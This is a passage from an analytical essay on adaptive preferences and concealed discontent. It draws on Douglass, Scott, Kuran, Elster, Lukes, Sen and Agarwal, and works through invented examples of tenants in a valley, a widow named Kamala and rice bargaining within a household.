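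A master can get slaves to say they are content, as in chapter 3, just by punishing those who say otherwise, whatever they privately think. To make a slave actually content, as in chapter 10, he has to keep the slave from reading, having time to himself, and talking to people like Douglass.

Douglass drew the remark from his own life. In 1834 his owner hired him out to William Freeland, who never struck him and whom he calls the best master he ever had, but by the start of 1835 he was planning to escape. Later, in Baltimore, he earned a dollar and a half a day as a caulker, sealing the seams of ships. His life became much easier, which only made him want freedom more. He had thought about freedom least in a chaotic shipyard where dozens of carpenters shouted orders at him all day, because he was too busy, not because anyone there had persuaded him that slavery was right.

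This is good evidence that kind treatment did not reconcile Douglass to slavery, but he was an unusual man who could read and ran a secret school for other slaves. He also goes too far when he says that a slave can be brought to feel that slavery is right "only when he ceases to be a man". On that view, any slave who was sincerely content had lost his humanity, which is a harsh judgment on someone for what his master did to him.

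While planning their escape in 1835, Douglass and the men who meant to go with him tried to hide their feelings, and he thinks they succeeded very well. Even Freeland's mother, who had lived alongside them, believed they were content. When constables came to arrest them, she brought biscuits for two of the men, Henry and John, and shouted at Douglass that they would never have thought of running away without him. She may have been partly right about his influence, since he had deliberately set out to fill their minds with thoughts of freedom. But he says he found them ready to listen, and when a constable threatened to shoot Henry if he would not let himself be tied, Henry told him to shoot.

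### Public and hidden transcripts

James Scott built a general theory on behaviour like this in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). The philosopher Daniel Little sets out its main distinction in *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009). The *public transcript* is how subordinates and the powerful openly deal with each other. The *hidden transcript* is what subordinates say where the powerful cannot observe them. Douglass and his friends kept to the public transcript when they told their captors they had never meant to run away. They had agreed on this answer by passing the words "Own nothing" to one another on the road to jail, while the constables were looking ahead.

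Scott expects the gap between what subordinates say in public and what they say in private to grow with the danger. He writes that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask", a line Cochrane quotes in a review of the book. Subordinates have good reason to act deferentially, and the powerful like to see it, so to outsiders nearly everything that happens in public looks like evidence that the weak accept their place. Most written records also document what happens in public.

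Scott's target is the theory of ideology that goes back to Marx. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, describes the textbook version, on which ideology keeps the dominated from seeing their own interests by making domination seem either legitimate or natural. Scott calls the first idea the *thick* theory of false consciousness, which requires subordinates to believe that the order is just. The *thin* theory requires them to believe only that it is inevitable. A serf who thinks God appointed his lord to rule him fits the thick theory, while one who thinks his lord is a thief but that there will always be lords fits the thin theory. Only the first serf could be said to approve of serfdom, so a defender of serfdom who appeals to the serfs' contentment needs the thick theory to be true.

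Scott rejects both theories, though he takes the thin one more seriously. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he admits that it is plausible, because most subordinate people have lived their whole lives inside a system whose main outlines never changed. Against the thick theory, he points out that people who accept their rulers' official values use them to make demands. Russian peasants rebelled in the name of the tsar, claiming that wicked officials had hidden his true wishes from them. Against the thin theory, he argues that people can imagine a different order without ever having seen one. Carnivals and popular prints showed a world turned upside down, with the poor man riding and the rich man walking, and slaves sang about Israel's deliverance from Egypt.

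Scott allows two exceptions. Subordinates may sincerely accept an order if many of them expect to reach the top of it eventually, as a bride who obeys her mother-in-law may expect to have daughters-in-law of her own. They may also accept it if the powerful isolate them and watch them so closely that they have no time offstage.

Some of Scott's evidence is first-hand, from fieldwork in a Malaysian village where poor farmers deferred to rich ones in public and criticized them in private. His 1990 book collects examples from many places and periods, and many come from fiction, including Euripides, Orwell, Zola and the Brer Rabbit stories, which Little mentions. One of Scott's main examples is Mrs Poyser, a tenant farmer's wife in George Eliot's *Adam Bede*, who finally tells the squire what she thinks of him. Eliot knew rural England well, and the scene shows clearly how a hidden transcript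 works. But it isn't evidence of how many real tenants' wives felt like Mrs Poyser, and examples chosen because they show hidden dissent cannot establish how common it is.

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist, made a different criticism of *Weapons of the Weak* in 1990. As a reader of *Analyzing peasant consciousness* summarises it in a comment, Mitchell thought that Scott read too much resistance into small acts, since peasants may limit themselves to such acts because they think their exploitation is inevitable. Scott elsewhere calls these acts everyday forms of resistance, and they include foot-dragging, false compliance and pilfering. On Lloyd's plantation, hungry boys and older slaves stole fruit from his garden, and in summer scarcely a day passed without a whipping for it. Their thefts show that they were hungry and that fear did not always stop them. They don't show whether the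 thieves thought slavery could end, which is what the thin theory is about. Mitchell's criticism seems right on this point, and it makes the thin theory more plausible than Scott allows.

The fights with Jepson's slaves are awkward for Scott as well. The slaves were talking among themselves, not performing for a master, and what they said was partly praise. A defender could reply that spies might have been listening. But if public praise is a mask and private praise is a mask worn for spies, then nothing a slave says could count as evidence of contentment, and the theory has the same fault as Mill's remark about the opiate. It is safer to conclude that public deference is very poor evidence of contentment, and that what people say offstage is much better evidence of whether they are content.

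### Ten tenants

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People hide their views from neighbours and colleagues as well as from masters. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and earlier work, he explained how a population that seems satisfied can turn against its rulers within weeks.

Suppose Ana's valley has ten tenants. Nine want the landlord gone, and the tenth, Tom, is fond of him. Each will complain openly only when enough others already do. The first tenant needs no others, the second and third need two each, the fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to Tom, who needs nine. The first tenant complains, and no one joins her. The landlord counts one discontented tenant and nine satisfied ones, when in fact nine are discontented and only Tom is satisfied.

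Then he evicts the second tenant's brother, and she becomes angry enough to complain if just one other person does. Two complainers are enough for the third tenant to join, three are enough for the fourth, and so on until all ten are complaining. Nobody has switched sides about the landlord, and the only change in willingness to speak is that the second tenant needs one fewer person to complain before she does.

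If the third tenant had needed three others to complain first instead of two, only two people would have complained. Nobody in the valley could have known beforehand which would happen, because the tenants know only their own thresholds. Tom's complaint is also false. He joined because everybody else had, so a visitor who arrives after the revolt will overestimate how much people hated the landlord, just as an earlier visitor would have underestimated it.

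Kuran applied the model to the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989. He cites a poll, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, that asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. About three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. The model predicts this surprise, because people who all hide their discontent do not know how widespread it is. However, East Germans would also have been surprised if many of them had been fairly content until 1989 and then changed their minds. A sudden revolt is consistent with hidden opposition, but it does not show how much opposition existed beforehand. Finding that out requires measuring opinion while people still have reason to hide it.

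### Counting without asking

One way to test such statements is to change who asks the questions. In the 1930s the American government paid interviewers to record the memories of former slaves. The historian Paul Escott later found that the former slaves had spoken more favourably of their old masters to white interviewers than to black ones.

Another is the *list experiment*, which lets people answer without revealing their own view. Suppose a pollster randomly divides 1,600 Russians into two equal groups. She shows the first group the names of three politicians and asks each person how many of them they support, but not which ones. She asks the second group the same question with Vladimir Putin's name added to the list. If the groups average 1.1 and 1.9, the difference of 0.8 has to come from the added name, because random groups should support the other three about equally. So about 80%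 support Putin, but a respondent who answers "two" has not revealed whether they support him.

The method has weaknesses. A respondent who supports nobody on the longer list has to answer "none", which reveals that he doesn't support Putin, so he may say "one" instead, which overstates Putin's support. People may also undercount when a list is longer, which understates it. The estimates are also noisy: if individual answers in the invented survey have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, compared with less than two for a direct question put to all 1,600.

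In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015. One of the lists, given in their PONARS Eurasia memo on the study, also titled *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, placed Putin beside three other party leaders, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. Asked directly, 86% of respondents in January and 88% in March said they supported Putin's activities. The list experiments put his support at about 80%.

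Fear may not explain the gap between direct answers and list estimates. Columbia SIPA, reporting on a talk Timothy Frye gave there, put the share of Russians who were not honest about Putin at 6 to 7% in the first experiment and 8 to 9% in the second. But the researchers also ran a placebo test, asking about three foreign leaders and adding Fidel Castro for half the sample, on the assumption that Russians have no reason to lie about him. According to PONARS Eurasia, 60% supported Castro when asked directly, and the list estimate was nine points lower. If the method understates Castro's support by nine points, it could understate Putin's by as much even when nobody is lying.

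The same problem made their later results hard to interpret. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022. Taken at face value, the new estimates put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls, but placebo tests again suggested that the method was producing at least part of the gap. The researchers called the picture ambiguous. The 2015 experiments are still good evidence against the view that Putin's support was mostly faked, since even the lower estimate was about 80%, but they don't show how strong that support was. PONARS Eurasia's *Why We Should Be Confident that Putin Is Genuinely Popular in Russia* allows that the 80% might be fervent supporters or might desert him at the slightest provocation.

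A list experiment also protects individuals but not the group. If Lloyd had run one on his slaves and got a low figure for contentment, he could not have known whom to sell, but he could have whipped everybody. His slaves would therefore have had reason to give high numbers. The method works only where people trust that they will not be punished as a group.

Surveys in Russia in 2020 and 2021 found that respondents who were led to think of Putin's ratings as relatively low reported less support for him, while telling people that his ratings were high made no difference. Support also fell in a list experiment in one of the surveys, which suggests that some people had really changed their minds and did not merely feel safer saying what they thought. In Kuran's example the tenants' private opinions stay fixed while their neighbours keep silent. But if people partly take their opinions from what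 others seem to think, some of the nine who want the landlord gone may see that their neighbours are quiet, decide that he isn't so bad, and become sincerely content because others had pretended to be.

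## Elster on the fox and the sour grapes

In the last version of Kuran's valley, tenants became content because their neighbours' silence misled them. Jon Elster studied a process that does not depend on neighbours, in which a person stops wanting something because they cannot have it, without noticing that this is the reason.

Elster set out the problem in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), an essay he reworked as a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983). His example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose somebody keeps the fox away from the grapes. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants will find that the fox has lost nothing, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them, and it is odd to justify depriving him by citing an opinion that the deprivation caused.

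Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. Wanting a great many things that one cannot get is hard to live with, and people escape the tension by coming to think less of those things. This happens, he says, "behind my back". The fox does not decide to dislike grapes. Elster compares the process to a drive, and to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people relieve the discomfort of a conflict between their attitudes and the facts by changing the attitude. (Psychologists have since run experiments on this kind of rationalisation.)

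Let X be everything a person can rank, and let S, her *feasible set*, be the part of X that she can actually have. Let R(S) be her ranking of X when S is her feasible set. The standard theory of choice assumes that R(S) does not depend on S. If an option disappears, she chooses something else but still ranks the options as she did before. Her preferences are adaptive in Elster's sense if R(S) changes with S, so that what she can have rises relative to what she can't, through a causal process that she does not direct.

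Elster imagines a free man who would rather be a civilian than a concentration camp prisoner, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, he can be only a prisoner or a guard. He now ranks being a guard first, being a civilian second and being a prisoner last, so his first choice is one of the options open to him.

The definition doesn't require that anyone oppress him, or that the new preference be bad for him, and Khader rejects it.

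### What else can change a person's wants

A farm labourer prefers to stay in the country, although factory wages in the city are higher. He moves anyway, and after a year he prefers the city. He may have found out that he likes city life, or he may have got used to it. Elster would tell these apart by sending him back. If he found out that he likes the city, he will go on preferring it, and if he only got used to it, he will soon prefer the country again. The test is not strict, because some addictions are irreversible too, and a man who has learned to like the city may later learn something that puts him off it.

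The distinction matters for Mill's judges, who have tried both of the pleasures they compare. Elster agrees that the preferences of people with experience should count for more, and he imagines a policy of letting everyone try the alternatives. He thinks, though, that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would be better informed but have less character. But if the judges prefer the city whenever they live there and the country whenever they live there, their verdict depends only on where they live when we ask them.

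Sometimes a person's wants match her options because she chose the options. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Elster calls this *precommitment*, and there is nothing suspicious about it. Other couples refuse to marry because they want to be sure their love is not an adaptation to being stuck. Elster doubts any arrangement can protect a couple from both dangers, since people who married for love may end up loving each other only because they can't leave.

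Elster makes a similar argument about subjects who glorify their rulers. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in classical antiquity, he argues that the glorification resulted from the submission, so a defender of the rulers can't cite it as proof that the subjects had wanted a master. Elster thinks the oppressed may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression without having created the oppression itself.

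Elster does not object to people reducing their wants on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. In what he calls *character planning*, a person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want something else. This often differs from sour grapes in its outcome as well as its process. A man in a less than perfect marriage can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him, as a planner would, or dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down, as the fox would. The fox's kind of adaptation also tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. But these are only tendencies, and Elster says that in general one has to look at how the want was formed.

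The fox is an imperfect example of Elster's idea of adaptive preferences. If a man who fails to get a promotion says that his superiors fear his ability, he has changed his view of the facts, which is wishful thinking. If he says that the top job is not worth having, he has changed his view of its value, which is adaptation. La Fontaine's fox is mistaken about the grapes when he says they are too green, and Elster admits that in this French version the fox has misperceived his situation.

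Some people want things *because* they can't have them. They prefer London when they live in Paris and Paris when they live in London. Like the fox's preferences, these wants depend on the feasible set, but in the opposite direction. Elster uses an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker to show how they can harm a person. Suppose a man always welcomes a trade that gives him more of whatever he is shortest of. He starts with half a loaf and one and a half pints of milk. He trades this for three quarters of a loaf and half a pint, then for a quarter of a loaf and three quarters of a pint, and finally for three eighths of a loaf and a quarter of a pint. He welcomed every trade but ends up with less bread and less milk than he started with. Curing him would improve both his welfare and his autonomy, whereas the fox, if cured, might regain a wish he can't fulfil and so be more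 autonomous but less happy.

### Closing the bridge

Elster uses this conflict to argue against utilitarianism. His example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain, which he supposes may have raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. A smaller example with invented numbers has the same structure.

A hundred people live in a valley, and the only way out is a bridge to the town. While the bridge is open, they all have jobs in the town. They have seen the college there and would love to attend, but none can afford it. If the landlord closes the bridge, they will have to farm, and after two years they will have adapted. The table gives the satisfaction, on a scale of ten, that each of them gets or would get from a year of each way of life.

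| | Wants while the bridge is open | Wants two years after it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 3 | 8 |
| A job in the town | 6 | 5 |
| College | 10 | 4 |

The hundred people get 600 points a year with the bridge open and eventually 800 with it closed. In the first two years after the closure they still have their old wants and get only 3 points each a year for farming, but they make up this loss in the next three years. Over twenty years each person gets 150 points if the bridge closes and 120 if it stays open. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction should therefore advise the landlord to close it, although everyone in the valley would vote against this.

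Some utilitarians avoid this advice because they think we can only know how people rank their options and cannot measure satisfaction on a scale. But the people in the valley rank a town job above farming while the bridge is open, and farming above a town job after it closes. Elster concludes that a theory limited to rankings gives no grounds for recommending either.

The result depends on the town raising people's wants without satisfying them. If the landlord could send everyone to college, and they then wanted nothing more, each would get 10 points and the utilitarian would recommend it, but reformers can often offer only a bridge to the town.

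Some evidence suggests that better opportunities do frustrate people. *The American Soldier*, a large study published in 1949, found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was easier to get. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had given the men excessive hopes. Elster suggests instead that men who see little chance of promotion stop wanting it, and start wanting it again when promotion becomes common enough and depends on general rules. He calls this *release* from adaptive preferences. Douglass's account of Baltimore, where an easier life made him want freedom more, fits this explanation, and nobody would conclude that his owner should have worked him harder to make him more content.

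The choice between Merton's explanation and Elster's matters because a utilitarian can reasonably ignore disappointment that comes from false beliefs about one's chances, but not disappointment that comes from higher ambitions. Elster admits a gap in his argument here, since the Industrial Revolution might not have frustrated people enough to make them worse off if they had judged their chances accurately. He replies that whether we accept utilitarianism should not depend on facts like these. This is weak, since utilitarians think that the right policy always depends on the facts. But the bridge example does not depend on false hopes, because the people in it know they can't afford college and want it anyway.

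A utilitarian might also accept the conclusion and ask what is wrong with closing the bridge if people really end up happier. Elster answers that a small loss of welfare cannot always outweigh a large gain in autonomy. He says we don't want to solve social problems with tranquillisers, and we don't want people to tranquillise themselves either. He is appealing to intuition here, and he grants that the proper role of intuitions in ethics is not well understood. He also doesn't say how much happiness a gain in autonomy is worth.

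### Which wants are autonomous

If autonomy can outweigh satisfaction, we need to know which wants are autonomous. Elster says he cannot provide a criterion. He can list many processes that make a want non-autonomous, but he can't say that a want produced by none of them is autonomous. Instead, he offers ways to rule out adaptation in particular.

A want is not an adaptation to necessity if the person is free to do otherwise and knows it. A woman who wants to stay at home and knows she could take a job may have other bad reasons for wanting this, but she is not making the best of having no choice. Mill's bride had no such alternative, so this test can't show whether her want to marry was an adaptation. A woman in her position might have wanted to marry whatever else was open to her. Elster treats unfulfilled wants as weaker evidence that a person's wants are not adaptations, because someone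 who wants many things she can't have evidently doesn't make a habit of limiting her wants to what she can get.

Elster also proposes, "quite tentatively", a rule about how preferences may change. When a person's options change, she may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she was indifferent between, but she should not reverse a strict preference. In symbols, if P₁ and P₂ are her strict preferences under the feasible sets S₁ and S₂, there should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. For example, if the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, giving up on the grapes should not make him prefer strawberries. The man in the camp breaks the rule twice, because he used to rank being a guard below both being a prisoner and being a civilian, and now ranks it above both. If he had instead become indifferent between being a prisoner and being a civilian,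 and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

The rule gets some cases wrong. A fox whose liking for grapes faded to indifference without his noticing would pass, although the process was just as blind. A monk who deliberately trained himself to prefer poverty to the wealth he gave up would fail, although he acted on purpose. The labourer who learned to like the city has also reversed his ranking of two options. We can excuse him because he would not reverse it again if he returned to the country, but then we need to know his history, and the rule was meant for the usual case where we don't.

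### Lukes on rulers who shape desires

In the valley, the landlord closed the bridge and left people's wants to adjust by themselves. Steven Lukes (1974) argued that the powerful can do more than that. Besides winning open disputes and keeping grievances off the agenda, they can shape other people's desires so that no grievance arises. Lukes called this third dimension of power "the supreme exercise of power". He thought it did not require the total control in *Brave New World*, because the powerful can also influence desires by controlling information, through the mass media and through the way children are brought up.

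Elster quotes this passage and finds it ambiguous. Lukes may mean that rulers deliberately produce the desires that suit them. Elster thinks this implausible because, on Veyne's account, rulers can inspire such attitudes only if they are not trying to. Elster calls such attitudes, like spontaneity, states that are essentially by-products, which nobody can produce by aiming at them directly. Or Lukes may mean only that the subjects' desires are useful to the rulers, but that does not explain why the subjects have them. On Elster's general view, described in the London Review of Books' review of his later book *Explaining Technical Change*, to explain something by its benefits, one has to show how the benefits feed back to produce it, as they do in natural selection. Elster thinks the subjects are content because frustration would be psychologically intolerable to them, and that their contentment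 also happens to suit the rulers.

Elster is right that the powerful can benefit from people's desires without having caused them, but he dismisses too quickly the idea that they shape those desires deliberately. Someone who can't fall asleep by trying can still take a sleeping pill, and a slaveholder who could not order a slave to believe in slavery could still keep him "thoughtless", as Douglass put it. Mill thought that men had organised the whole education of girls with similar aims. Lukes's point about power can also hold without any intention to shape desires. The landlord's control of the bridge would explain why people in the valley like farming even if he had never thought about what they liked.

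The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose the landlord closes the bridge and also pays a preacher to denounce the town every Sunday. If the sermons make people content, their contentment should fade when the sermons stop, even if the bridge stays closed. If adaptation makes them content, their contentment should outlast the sermons and fade when the bridge opens. Both causes may be at work, in which case few people may cross if a reformer opens the bridge but leaves the preacher in place.

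### Does it matter where a preference came from?

Elster opens his chapter with La Fontaine's fable, which ends by asking, in the fox's defence, whether he didn't do better than complain.

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Hugh Breakey defends the Stoic and Epicurean advice to drop desires that one's circumstances will not allow one to satisfy. Such desires bring disappointment and anxiety, and they use up effort that could go to something achievable. Most of us wished as children that we could fly, and we are better off for having got over it. Breakey calls this *Hellenistic adaptation*, and he thinks the fox goes wrong by taking a further step, from "I would do well not to want these grapes" to "these grapes are not worth wanting". A woman in an illiberal society may sensibly stop wanting a career. If she comes to believe that a career would be wrong for her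 daughters even if the society changed, she is reasoning like the fox.

Breakey also thinks that Elster draws too sharp a line between blind adaptation and Stoic discipline. A jilted man who burns old photographs and tells himself to get over it is shaping his own wants without any philosophical training. That seems right, but Breakey also counts largely unconscious changes as Hellenistic adaptation, and it is hard to see why a person who never noticed the change has governed herself any more than the fox has.

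Breakey's most useful suggestion is that an adapted preference is a good reason to respect what a person accepts or refuses for herself, but not a good basis for deciding what opportunities others should have. The farmers' contentment would be a reason not to march them across the bridge, but not a reason to keep the bridge closed to their children. This deals with much of what worried Elster without requiring us to find out whose wants are autonomous. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction to decide about the bridge is using the farmers' preferences for the purpose that Breakey rules out.

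The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further in defending adaptive preferences. According to Breakey, Bruckner thinks that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she formed it. Breakey supports him with the example of Amy, whose parents coerced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now grown up and free of them, and she loves the game, so stopping her from playing would do her real harm.

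Amy's case shows that a preference with a bad history can deserve respect. But she is not a counterexample to Elster, because she is free to give up tennis and knows it, so her preference passes his first test. Someone like the Deferential Wife is a harder case for Bruckner, because she would examine her preferences by the same values that produced them and would probably approve of them all. Bruckner accepts that some reflection is too poor to count and that requiring full information would be too demanding, but this leaves unclear how much reflection is enough.

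Breakey meets the same problem in a passage from the Stoic Epictetus, who says that men flatter girls from the age of fourteen, and that the girls, seeing that men value them only for giving pleasure, begin to adorn themselves and place all their hopes in that. Breakey thinks these girls have adapted in error, because they don't know about other ways to be happy or how short-lived this one is, and would not endorse their hopes if they were better informed. That may be right if other ways were open to them. But if their society offered them nothing else, a well-informed girl might reflect carefully and endorse the same hopes, just as Mill's girls had good reason to make themselves agreeable to men. The unjust arrangement would then have made her preference rational.

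Elster argues that ethics has to look at the history of people's wants as well as their present wants. He compares this with Robert Nozick's view that we can't tell whether a distribution of property is just without knowing how people acquired it. The comparison is imperfect, since the history of a field matters because someone else may have a better claim to it, and nobody else has a claim to a woman's wish to farm.

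Dale Dorsey (2017) raises this sort of doubt about the whole idea of adaptive preferences. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are bad preferences, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Two cases support him. We adapt to being unable to fly, and nothing is wrong with that. We also have good reason to worry about a tenant who has got used to being hungry, but his hunger seems to be reason enough, without any theory of how he came to accept it.

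*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some of these preferences rest on an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. A woman who once wanted a job for the sake of independence might come to say that independence means running her own kitchen. Dorsey could accept this and still say that what is wrong with her preference is the mistake, which someone could make without adapting to anything.

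The origin of a preference still matters if we use the preference as evidence. Once the bridge has been closed for a while, the farmers will sincerely say that farming is the better life, even if it is much worse. We learn as little from their answer about which life is better as a visitor learned about the masters from the slaves' answers in Douglass. *Disability, rationality, and justice* makes a related distinction between adaptive preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's well-being and those that are unreliable guides to justice. It holds that both are non-autonomous, but only the first are irrational. On this view, a farmer may be rational in wanting what he has, yet his preference may be a poor guide to whether the landlord was entitled to close the bridge.

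The point about well-being will not persuade anyone who thinks a good life is just getting what one wants. On that view, the farmers' preferences determine which life is better for them rather than giving evidence about it, so there is no further fact for them to be wrong about.

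## Sen on the widows who reported good health

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they live. He relied on the difference between stating a preference and reporting one's health. A farmer who says that farming is the better life may only be reporting what she prefers, but if she says that she is healthy, a doctor can check.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discusses a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after a famine in Bengal. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, call it India's first public health survey. Sen compares what widows and widowers told the investigators about their own health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose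 "indifferent".

Going by their own answers, the widows were much healthier. Sen thinks this very unlikely because Indian widows were a particularly deprived group. He takes their answers as a sign that they had got used to poor health.

The percentages can't establish this, because they compare what the two groups said about their health, not what a doctor would have found. The groups may also have differed in ways that affected their health. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports that about 55% of Indian women over sixty are widows but only about 15% of men are widowers, partly because husbands are on average six years older. If healthy men also remarried more easily, those who remained widowers in 1944 would have been unusually sick. Some widows may have known they were ill and hidden it from an official, as the slaves Douglass described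 hid their discontent from strangers.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, gives an example of how survey results can mislead. One survey of people who received cooked food during the 1943 famine found that more men than women had died. But most of the recipients were probably women, and a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, since she has a husband. Those surveyed were therefore more likely to have lost a man, even if equal numbers of men and women had died.

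A widow could mistakenly think her health was good and still be miserable, or know that she was ill and be cheerful. The Singur survey is evidence about how people judge facts, so Sen needs a further argument to apply it to happiness.

### What Sen would measure instead

Sen also argues that deprived people may be used to inequality, may not know that change is possible, or may have given up hope of it. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what they can get, because this saves them from disappointment. Elster's fox does something similar, but Sen does not require the process to be unconscious or irrational. He concludes that a hungry and sick person can be "high up in the scale of happiness or desire-fulfilment" (Sen 1985, quoted in LibreTexts).

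Sen proposes to judge a person's well-being by what she is able to do and be. He uses the word *functionings* for the things she actually does and is, such as being well nourished, being free of avoidable disease, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. Her *capability* is her real opportunity to achieve such functionings. A woman who fasts for religious reasons and a woman who has no food may be equally undernourished, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

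Kamala is an invented example. In her first year as a widow, she wants to eat two meals a day, see a doctor when she is ill, and be able to read her son's letters. She gets one meal a day. By the fifth year, she wants only that one meal. In the sixth year, a free clinic opens in her village, and nothing else changes.

| | First year | Fifth year | Sixth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of ten | 3 | 7 | 7 |
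| Wants satisfied | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Meals a day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can get treatment | no | no | yes |
| Can read | no | no | no |

If we judge Kamala's life by her satisfaction or her wants, it improved greatly over the first five years, although she got no more food, care or schooling, and the clinic then made no difference. Her capabilities didn't improve until the clinic opened. A government that wanted to help people like Kamala would do better to measure their capabilities.

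Sen still gives happiness some weight, since he includes the capability to be happy among those that matter. He denies only that happiness can measure all the other capabilities.

Sen's measure has its own difficulties. Kamala may never go to the clinic because she thinks breathlessness is part of getting old. In LibreTexts, Ingrid Robeyns points out that a person can have a capability without believing it is open to her or that she ought to use it. A researcher who counts only capabilities will mistake her failure to use it for a free choice. If the researcher instead counts the people who receive treatment, he will classify someone who refuses it for good reasons as deprived.

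Someone also has to decide which capabilities matter, and how much. If the clinic opened but Kamala's relatives stopped giving her a meal, we would have to weigh health care against food to say whether she was better off. Sen accepts that capabilities have no common unit and that people have to evaluate them. Robeyns notes that if a deprived group makes these judgments for itself, its members may leave out whatever they have learned not to hope for, so adaptation can distort this measure too. Nussbaum tries to avoid the problem by drawing up a list of capabilities. Sen replies more practically that in poor countries there are great advantages in looking at length of life, nutrition, disease and schooling, which researchers can measure without asking people how they feel.

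Sen also considers the objection that personal welfare is a foreign idea in some traditional societies. Researchers had often observed that a typical village woman in India would not understand a question about her own welfare, or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen replies that hunger and disease harm her whether or not she thinks in these terms. He also separates a person's well-being from her *agency*, her pursuit of whatever goals she has. A grandmother who gives her food to her grandson may achieve what she wants, and that may be a good reason not to stop her, but she is still underfed.

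### How a wife's view of her interests affects her share

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, a 1990 book chapter, Sen argues that women's perceptions also affect how much they get. He starts from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining and rejects economic models that treat a household as one person or assume that a benevolent head shares everything out. In a bargaining model, a husband and wife both gain by living together, but they can divide the gains in many ways, and among the divisions worth considering, one that is better for her is worse for him.

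The result depends on each person's *breakdown position*, which is how well off that person would be if the two stopped cooperating. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over their breakdown positions.

Suppose a couple can produce 12 kilos of rice a week together, while apart he would have 4 kilos and she would have 2. They gain 6 kilos by cooperating. If each cares only about their own rice, the product of their gains is largest when each gains 3, so he gets 7 kilos and she gets 5.

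Sen thinks three things affect the outcome, and one is the breakdown position. If the wife finds work that would bring her 4 kilos on her own, they will divide the rice equally, 6 kilos each.

A second factor is how she perceives her interests. Suppose she has no job, but counts every kilo her husband gets as worth a quarter of a kilo to her, whether or not they live together. At the old division, she counts her 5 kilos plus a quarter of his 7, which is 3.75 more than the 3 she would count if they parted. His gain is 3, so the product of their gains is 11.25. If he gets 8 kilos and she gets 4, her perceived gain is 3 and his is 4, so the product is 12, the largest possible. She now gets a kilo less than before, and although she is pleased to see him eat it, it does not nourish her.

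The third factor is how much each person seems to contribute. If both think of the rice as his because he sells it, he will tend to get more of it. Nash's model leaves this out.

Sen gives no formula and claims only that each factor pushes the outcome in a certain direction. The direction of the second factor is less certain than it seems, because it depends on what is wrong with the wife's perception. Suppose she cares only about her own rice but values every kilo at half its real worth to her. Nash's solution would still give her 5 kilos, because halving all her gains halves the product of the couple's gains for every division, so the same division still has the largest product. She gets less if she counts her husband's gains as partly her own, or if she thinks she has no use for more than a certain amount.

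Sen illustrates perceived contributions with Maria Mies's study of women in Narsapur, India, who made lace for the world market. Their employers recruited them as housewives filling their spare time, and the women came to think of lacemaking as less than work. They could not bargain for a fair wage. Zarina Bhatty found the opposite among women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and most said their families treated them better because they earned.

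These effects can build up over time, because a wife with little power gets less schooling and worse work, which leaves her with less power later and less to pass on to her daughters. Sen adds that the result may eventually seem natural and legitimate to everyone, including her.

Sen tested his view on figures for 1980 from five regions of Africa and Asia. In Africa outside the north, women's rate of "gainful" work was 64.5% of men's, and women lived about 7% longer than men. In southern Asia the figure was 33.6%, and women died slightly younger than men. But in northern Africa it was only 15.8%, and women still lived 5% longer. He says these figures are not conclusive. Paid work also helps a wife in all three ways at once, so even a perfect correlation between women's work and their relative longevity would not show that her perceptions mattered separately from her ability to support herself.

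### Agarwal's objection

The economist Bina Agarwal thinks Sen puts too much weight on perceptions. In *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations* (1997), she argues that "compliance need not imply complicity," because women in South Asia mostly know their interests but lack the power to press them openly.

Her evidence is what women do without their husbands' knowledge. Women in Bangladeshi villages told researchers about wives who stored rice in a neighbour's house or had a neighbour raise a goat for them. Most said that they hid their savings, in places such as the roof or under piles of cloth. In Sri Lanka, women who worked with coconut fibre hid their money in several places, so that after a beating a woman could reveal one and her husband would think he had everything. A wife who has planned for this knows that her interests differ from her husband's.

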